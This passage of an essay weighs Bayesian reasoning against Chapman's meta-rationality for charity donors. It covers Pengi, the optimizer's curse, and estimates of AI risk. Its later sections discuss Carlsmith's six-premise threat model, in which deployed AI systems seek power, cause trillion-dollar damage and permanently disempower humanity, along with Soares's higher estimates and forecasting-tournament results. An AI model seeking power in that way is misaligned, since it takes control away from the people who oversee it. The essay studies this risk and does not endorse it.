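Some LessWrong readers conceded less, arguing that a statement about all ravens is just a long string of "ands" (this raven is black, and that one is, and so on), infinitely long if necessary. With ten ravens and ten crows, each either black or white, there are 2²⁰ possible worlds, or about a million. A prior over those worlds gives a probability to every statement about the birds' colours. One reader added that Chapman's complaint about updating applies to a plain "and" too, since knowing how much the evidence raises the probability of A does not determine how much it raises the probability of "A and B". This reasoning is sound for small worlds, but with 300 birds there are more possible worlds than atoms in the observable universe, too many to consider one by one.

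Chapman wrote that nobody had a general theory of formulas that mix probabilities and quantifiers freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* likewise describes a recent trend towards connecting the two subjects and away from a single framework. Chapman doesn't recommend another calculus, and he thinks the known alternatives also fail where probability theory does. His argument therefore undercuts the claim that probabilities cover all of reasoning, but it gives a donor no reason to replace them with another formal system.

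### Breakfast, penguins and fruitcake

Someone also has to apply the formula. To use P(3) = 1/6, a person must roll the die so that it tumbles properly, which small children can't do reliably. They must count the spots and know that the formula refers to a six-sided die, not a twenty-sided one.

Chapman's main example of such skill, on Meaningness, is making breakfast. The ingredients of an omelette run, stick and crumble, so cooks watch and adjust rather than follow a plan that specifies every finger movement. Chapman says no one can state which finger motions they use to grip a spatula, or which visual features show that the omelette is done. This is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and Chapman thinks formal reasoning rests on it too. In *The ethnomethodological flip*, he describes formal rationality as a specialized use of everyday reasonableness, because people need ordinary perception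 and improvisation to turn a situation into symbols and to turn the answer back into action. He rejects the idea that reasonableness is a defective version of formal rationality.

Chapman and Philip Agre had built programs based on a similar view of action. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman 1987) describes a program that plays a video game without an explicit model of the game's world. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both sides can kick the blocks (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Chapman says that the programs he and Agre wrote coped with random events and limited information, and got information by looking when they needed it. He says anyone could read the code and see that it contained no probabilities.

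In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) explains the approach with a simpler program, Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks that spell "fruitcake". With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, far too many for a program to list. Blockhead keeps track of only five places at a time. It marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying, finds another block with the same letter, and moves anything on top of that block to the table without recording what it is. It then puts the block in place and moves up one level in the original stack. A circuit of 152 logic gates controls the process.

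These programs prove that a system can act competently under uncertainty without representing probabilities, but not that it acts as well as possible. Blockhead's blocks involve no uncertainty, and Chapman wrote the program in a day to solve what he called a trivial problem. He also admitted that Pengi worked only in its own domain, did not improve with practice, and could not detect some new situations. Pengi's designers had already worked out what it should look at, and everything it needed was on the screen. Chapman took a principle for this kind of action from a cookbook, "it's right in front of you", but a donor comparing vaccines with space research does not have everything they need in front of them.

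### Alexander's defence of "pop Bayesianism"

Chapman complained on Meaningness about a movement he called pop Bayesianism. He wrote that its followers treat Bayes' rule as a sacred symbol although they can rarely apply it, and that the lesson they draw from it is the common-sense advice not to be so sure of your beliefs, especially when you see evidence against them. He worried that the mathematics would make them overconfident.

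In *On first looking into Chapman's “Pop Bayesianism”*, Alexander answered that many people have not absorbed this lesson. When he was a medical student, he and others discussed whether to commit a man to hospital who had made some vaguely suicidal remarks. One student thought any chance of suicide was enough reason to commit him. Alexander objected that everyone has some chance of killing themselves, and the senior psychiatrist agreed with him.

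Alexander accepts that people don't need probability theory to make good everyday decisions, just as they don't need grammar to speak. He thinks they need it for questions they can't handle by instinct, such as those in politics, religion, philosophy and charity. This is a good answer to the breakfast example, because people learn to cook from their mistakes but seldom find out which of their donations did no good. It is less helpful on where hypotheses come from, because someone comparing unfamiliar causes also needs good judgement to set up the comparison, and has had just as little practice at that.

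Chapman replied in the comments that Bayesianism is "extremely limited" rather than wrong, and that the word means almost nothing if it just refers to thinking sensibly. The commenter Vaniver suggested a more definite meaning, in which a Bayesian sees uncertainty as a fact about their own mind, puts numbers on it, and decides by expected value. Chapman asked how often Vaniver did this and how well it worked. He said that he did it very occasionally himself and would like to know how to do it more.

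### A standard and a method

Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* quotes a conversation between Chapman and Julia Galef, a prominent rationalist. Galef said there is one correct model of reasoning in theory, but no single rule can approximate it in practice. Chapman thought separating the ideal from practical advice might be the key to their disagreement. But he wondered whether an ideal that nobody can achieve even in principle is a good thing.

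Yudkowsky defends such ideals with the example of a maze. It has a shortest path, even though a walker at a junction can't tell which turn to take. A walker with a poor memory can keep a hand on the left wall, which is a good rule when walls connect the entrance to the exit. They should follow this rule even if the owner truthfully tells them that the shortest path goes right, because if they leave the wall once, they could end up circling a disconnected section forever. The shortest path still exists, and thinking about it may inspire someone to write a phone app that finds a quicker way out. Similarly, Yudkowsky says, no other way of updating has a better expected score than Bayes' rule, whether or not anyone can do the calculation. Pengi isn't a counterexample, because it could be the equivalent of a good wall-following rule.

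This answers the complaint that people can seldom use Bayes' rule. It does less to answer Chapman's point about hypotheses, because the shortest path is well defined only once someone has decided what counts as a path. Yudkowsky mentions someone in a wheelchair who must avoid the stairs, and someone else who reaches the exit sooner by cycling around the outside. He is right that neither case makes the geometry false, but for a question like the cause of manic depression, most of the difficulty is in finding the right geometry.

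In *Against strong Bayesianism* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticizes the ideal itself, arguing that a standard that ignores limits on computation is a poor guide for reasoners who have such limits. Yudkowsky's phone app is a fair reply for mazes, where a walker can count steps, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure how far a person's judgement falls short of the ideal.

### No manual for meta-rationality

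Some LessWrong readers complained that Chapman gave them nothing concrete to use. Drossbucket's *Metarationality* (2017) quotes one of them, Viliam. He listed useful tools from Yudkowsky's essays, such as Bayes' theorem and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long projects will take), but saw no similar content in meta-rationality.

Chapman (2024), in *Meta-rational practices*, replies that there can be no technical manual for meta-rationality, because any job that a definite method can do needs only rationality. He compares his advice to a guide to a wilderness area, which describes landmarks and suggests what equipment to take. One of his examples is a tidy model of a new epidemic that omits growing religious opposition to the countermeasures, because nobody can predict in numbers how strong it will become. The model can't make the predictions its builders wanted, but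 they might adapt it into a rougher, qualitative guide. Chapman warns that the factors people leave out because they are too vague usually cause trouble later.

The newest posts in Chapman's newsletter, *Meta-rationality*, include case studies of choosing a web framework and of how the statement "HIV is the cause of AIDS" is true. In another post, he advises readers to ask how and why to use probability theory, and whether a different approach to uncertainty would be better.

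In his reply, Chapman explains why he has no manual, but not how to recognize good meta-rational judgement except by its results. He says that success looks like inexplicable "magic" to a rationalist, but lucky success would look the same. His individual maxims are easier to test. A team of forecasters could list the factors they left out of each model, and later count how often one of those factors caused an error. This would show whether his warning about omitted factors is worth following, though it wouldn't vindicate meta-rationality as a whole.

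### The optimizer's curse

Charity evaluators have a specific reason to worry about what their models leave out. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimate is probably worth less than its estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest averages 0.85 because its error is usually positive.

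As titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you*, the curse also favours options that people are less certain about. If the error in one of the three options' estimates had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, that option would come top almost half the time, and when it did, its estimate would be about 8 too high.

The shrinkage formula in Karnofsky's 2011 post can correct for this if its inputs are right. In Smith and Winkler's example the true values don't vary, so s is 0 and the formula reduces every estimate to 0, which is correct. But only someone who already knew the options were equally good would have chosen that prior.

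The 2019 essay on Coverage Critic takes up Chapman's critique here. Its author, also named Smith, had spent about two and a half years at GiveWell, mostly as the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses. Smith argues that Bayesian corrections for the curse are often unrealistic, and that it is a mistake to try to understand all uncertainty through precise probabilities. The essay uses Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one whose solution doesn't really solve the original.

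GiveWell shares some of these doubts. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it says it doesn't know whether its adjustments for the curse are correct, because checking them would require true values that it typically can't observe. Before investing more in modelling, it plans to consider factors outside the model: expert opinion, track records and the qualities of each organization. It has not yet decided how to apply these factors consistently across programmes.

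The optimizer's curse is a result in probability theory, so it is hardly evidence against using probabilities. It also affects donors who rely on intuition. Someone who funds whichever charity feels most promising is still choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates, and should expect to be disappointed too.

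## When to trust intuition about AI risk

Salamon later helped run workshops for computer scientists considering work on the risks of AI. In a LessWrong discussion, she described a lesson from these workshops called "the tacit and the explicit". It explained the distinction much as Polanyi had, also using the example of a bicycle, and stressed that a rider can't tell by inspecting her own movements which ones keep her upright and which are superstition.

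Salamon wanted to prevent two errors. One is to dismiss gut feelings entirely, which can lead people to abandon a research idea before they have had time to develop it. The other is to treat a gut feeling as knowledge someone has already checked. Her examples of the second include the feeling that "the future can't be that weird".

Hardly anyone admits to the first error. When Salamon named one LessWrong commenter as prone to it, the commenter objected that, as a designer, he could see that a layout was wrong without being able to justify every detail. So the disagreement is about how much a feeling should count. AI risk is a hard case because nobody has seen what happens after a civilization builds machines more capable than itself.

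### Six premises and their product

An argument that is written out still relies on intuition. Suppose a conclusion needs six premises, each 90% likely if the earlier ones are true. The conclusion is then 53% likely. With six premises at 80% it is 26% likely, and with six at 65% only 8%. Few people could explain why they would give a claim about the 2050s a probability of 80% rather than 65%, but the choice changes the conclusion's probability more than threefold.

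The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results for the long-term future. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the estimate much too low and gave quick figures of his own for Carlsmith's six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

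| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
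| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He had also allowed for doubts he could describe only loosely. One was a sense that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. Another was that most of the people he discussed AI with already worried about it.

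Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, so multiplying n steps gives roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls in between.

Yudkowsky had already named this mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had got through four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how much he would learn about Trump if Trump won the early stages.

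A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true in a dangerous world and a 35% chance in a safe one. Each premise on its own then has a 65% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 8%. But the true chance that all six hold is 37%, because each premise that comes true is evidence that the world is dangerous. The probability of the second premise rises to 79% once the first has come true, and that of the sixth rises to 95% once the other five have. The multiplication rule is correct, but it requires these rising probabilities, which people find hard to estimate by imagination.

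Yudkowsky also complained that staged estimates often omit other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith agreed that this made his figure a lower bound, though he would have added only a percentage point or two.

However, the number of steps explains little of the gap between the two men. Carlsmith also gave a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that splitting the argument did not distort his estimate. But Soares got 77% from the three premises and 69% from the six, a difference of only 8 points. Most of the disagreement is about the third and fifth of the six premises. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for those two and kept his own for the rest, his 5% would become 27%.

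The argument over the fifth premise is about how governments would react to an early disaster. Soares called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that it would not even bring a worldwide end to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares partly agreed, but doubted that there would be an AI system that could do that much damage without being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith attributed the disagreement to a difference in their intuitions.

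Carlsmith also denied that there is a general rule for or against splitting a claim into parts. The claim that someone will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, consists of several unlikely parts, so anyone assessing it should multiply the probabilities. Other claims have one underlying cause, which should be its own premise. Telling the two kinds of claim apart takes what he called "discriminating taste", which is close to the judgement that Chapman says people need before they can use a formula.

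Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* by noting that companies routinely estimate what share of people will complete a process by estimating each step, and do much better this way than by guessing the total. Yudkowsky had cited only two failures, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics, which is too few to judge by. A commenter added that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, used staged estimates all the time. But companies can count how many people drop out at each step, and Carlsmith had no such counts.

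### Feelings that lag behind beliefs

Carlsmith decided soon after publishing that his 5% risk estimate was too low. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explains that he had given the relevant AI systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, so the 5% estimate implied that, once they existed, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would avoid catastrophe. He did not expect to feel that calm when faced with a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

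He had known about the argument since 2013 and took it seriously, but it never felt real. Late one night he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford how to imagine AI killing everyone, who answered "whirling knives". At the time, he took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong.

Carlsmith now gives less weight to feeling calm about AI as a sign that the risk is low. Young men who sign up for a war may say they expect some of their friends to die, and still be shocked when they reach the trenches. Everyone knows they will die, but a patient who sees scans of a fatal illness seems to learn it again. In both cases, their earlier calm was no evidence that they were safe. Carlsmith noticed the same thing in himself when he tried one of the new language models and was startled by progress he had predicted.

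He illustrates the error with arithmetic. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. They will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But because such a model is still far away, they may imagine feeling only 20% worried about it, which lowers today's estimate to 18%.

The same reasoning limits how far anyone can expect to change their mind. A consistent reasoner can see at most a 50% chance that one of their probabilities will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 1 in 5 million. Someone who holds that figure, and who would move to 1% after seeing an impressive enough model, must now think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of seeing one. The limit also applies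 to people who are 99.99% sure of doom.

Carlsmith's argument exposes a conflict between present calm and expected fear, but it can't show which one to correct. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will be terrified on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their current estimate of the chance of a crash. Carlsmith calls the choice between the two feelings a judgement call. He sides with his future self because that self will have seen more, and he would defer to it just as readily if it turned out to be less afraid.

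### Doubt and worry that outrun the reasons

Some people cannot find the flaw in the case for alarm about AI but are still not persuaded. The forecaster Nuño Sempere came close to this position in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023). He gave his reasons for thinking that people go wrong somewhere when they treat an AI catastrophe as nearly certain. He then warned that putting a doubt into words can turn into rationalization, and that he might do better to trust his uneasiness than the reasons he had given for it. He still considered the risk important.

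A person who has watched many confident predictions fail may sensibly feel uneasy about the next one before finding the error in it. Alexander's learned helplessness and Karnofsky's cluster thinking both allow for this response. But the feeling that the future can't be that weird would produce the same unease whether or not the argument was sound.

Some people use "gut feeling" to mean a first impression, which can change with the last thing they read. Others mean the sense that remains after months of reading, argument and sleep. Sempere's doubt is clearly the second kind. A considered feeling like this has had time to absorb explicit reasoning, and people can examine it to find its sources, some of which will be good and others worthless.

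The worry of researchers such as Soares also rests partly on intuition. He gives many reasons for pessimism, but nobody could derive a probability of 95% from them, and he expected his figures to rise with further thought. He and Yudkowsky have spent years on the problem, and people with that much experience often notice patterns before they can describe them. Carlsmith took this seriously enough to suggest a different argument with two steps. Readers first estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2070, then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows.

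Because that second step is about the judges, their past predictions are relevant. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and developed many of the early arguments. It also gives evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. That record on other questions is a fair reason to discount his confidence about AI risk, but it does not make the opposite view correct.

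People worried about AI risk can also protect an intuition from evidence. Carlsmith overheard one of them say in 2018 that he would accept experimental results as a reason for more concern, but never for less. This is inconsistent, because if a warning sign would raise the probability of disaster, its absence has to lower it, at least a little.

### How experience trains intuition

Whether such judgements deserve trust depends largely on whether feedback has trained them, as Muehlhauser argued about people who run businesses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying the skill of firefighters, expected to disagree on this question. After several years of work, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which reviews research from both traditions. The environment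 must offer reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers made part of this tacit knowledge explicit by questioning the nurses about particular cases. They identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and later turned them into a training programme for new nurses.

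As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that skill at one task often fails to carry over to a related one. They put long-term political forecasts in the worst category, where there is almost nothing to learn. In Tetlock's 15-year study, experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

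AI researchers find out within days or weeks whether a training method works, so they may well have good intuitions about the next model. Nobody has had feedback on whether humanity will keep control of systems more capable than itself, which is a reason to trust both calm and worried intuitions less. The lack of feedback doesn't mean the risk is small, nor does it provide an estimate to use in place of intuition.

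A separate line of research compares experts with statistical rules. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, such as diagnoses and suicide attempts. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein report that the rules did better in 63 of the 136 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

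Defenders of calculation can't simply cite this result in support of Carlsmith's method. According to Kahneman and Klein, building a good rule requires a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. There are no earlier cases of human extinction, and Carlsmith's six numbers are the kind of judgement that the rules replaced.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were fitted to, because people often judge the same facts inconsistently and a formula doesn't. The finding applies in part to AI risk, since someone whose estimate swings between 1% and 10% with their mood is inconsistent in the same way. Averaging estimates written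 down on many days would remove some of this noise, but not an error that is there every day.

### A tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were either specialists in fields related to existential risk or superforecasters, who had a record of accurate judgement on short-range questions. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

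The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. The specialists knew more about AI, but people who fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying it. Although the superforecasters had practiced with feedback, their practice questions resolved far sooner than 2100.

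By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. Language models scored much higher than most participants had expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The average probability given to these four outcomes was 24.6% among the specialists and 9.7% among the superforecasters.

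Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the specialists did worse there. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports Karnofsky's case for pooling several views, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

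The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that participants' accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. It found no significant correlation between that accuracy and how worried participants were about extinction.

Fast progress in AI is direct evidence about Carlsmith's first premise but much weaker evidence about the others. If he had been certain in 2021 that the systems he described were coming, and had changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen only from 5% to 8%. A much higher estimate would have required him to change his mind about how hard such systems are to control or how people would respond to the first failures. Superforecasters who underestimated AI's results at the mathematics olympiad have good reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI improves. They may also want to raise their estimates of extinction risk, but how much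 depends on premises about which those results provide little evidence.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.
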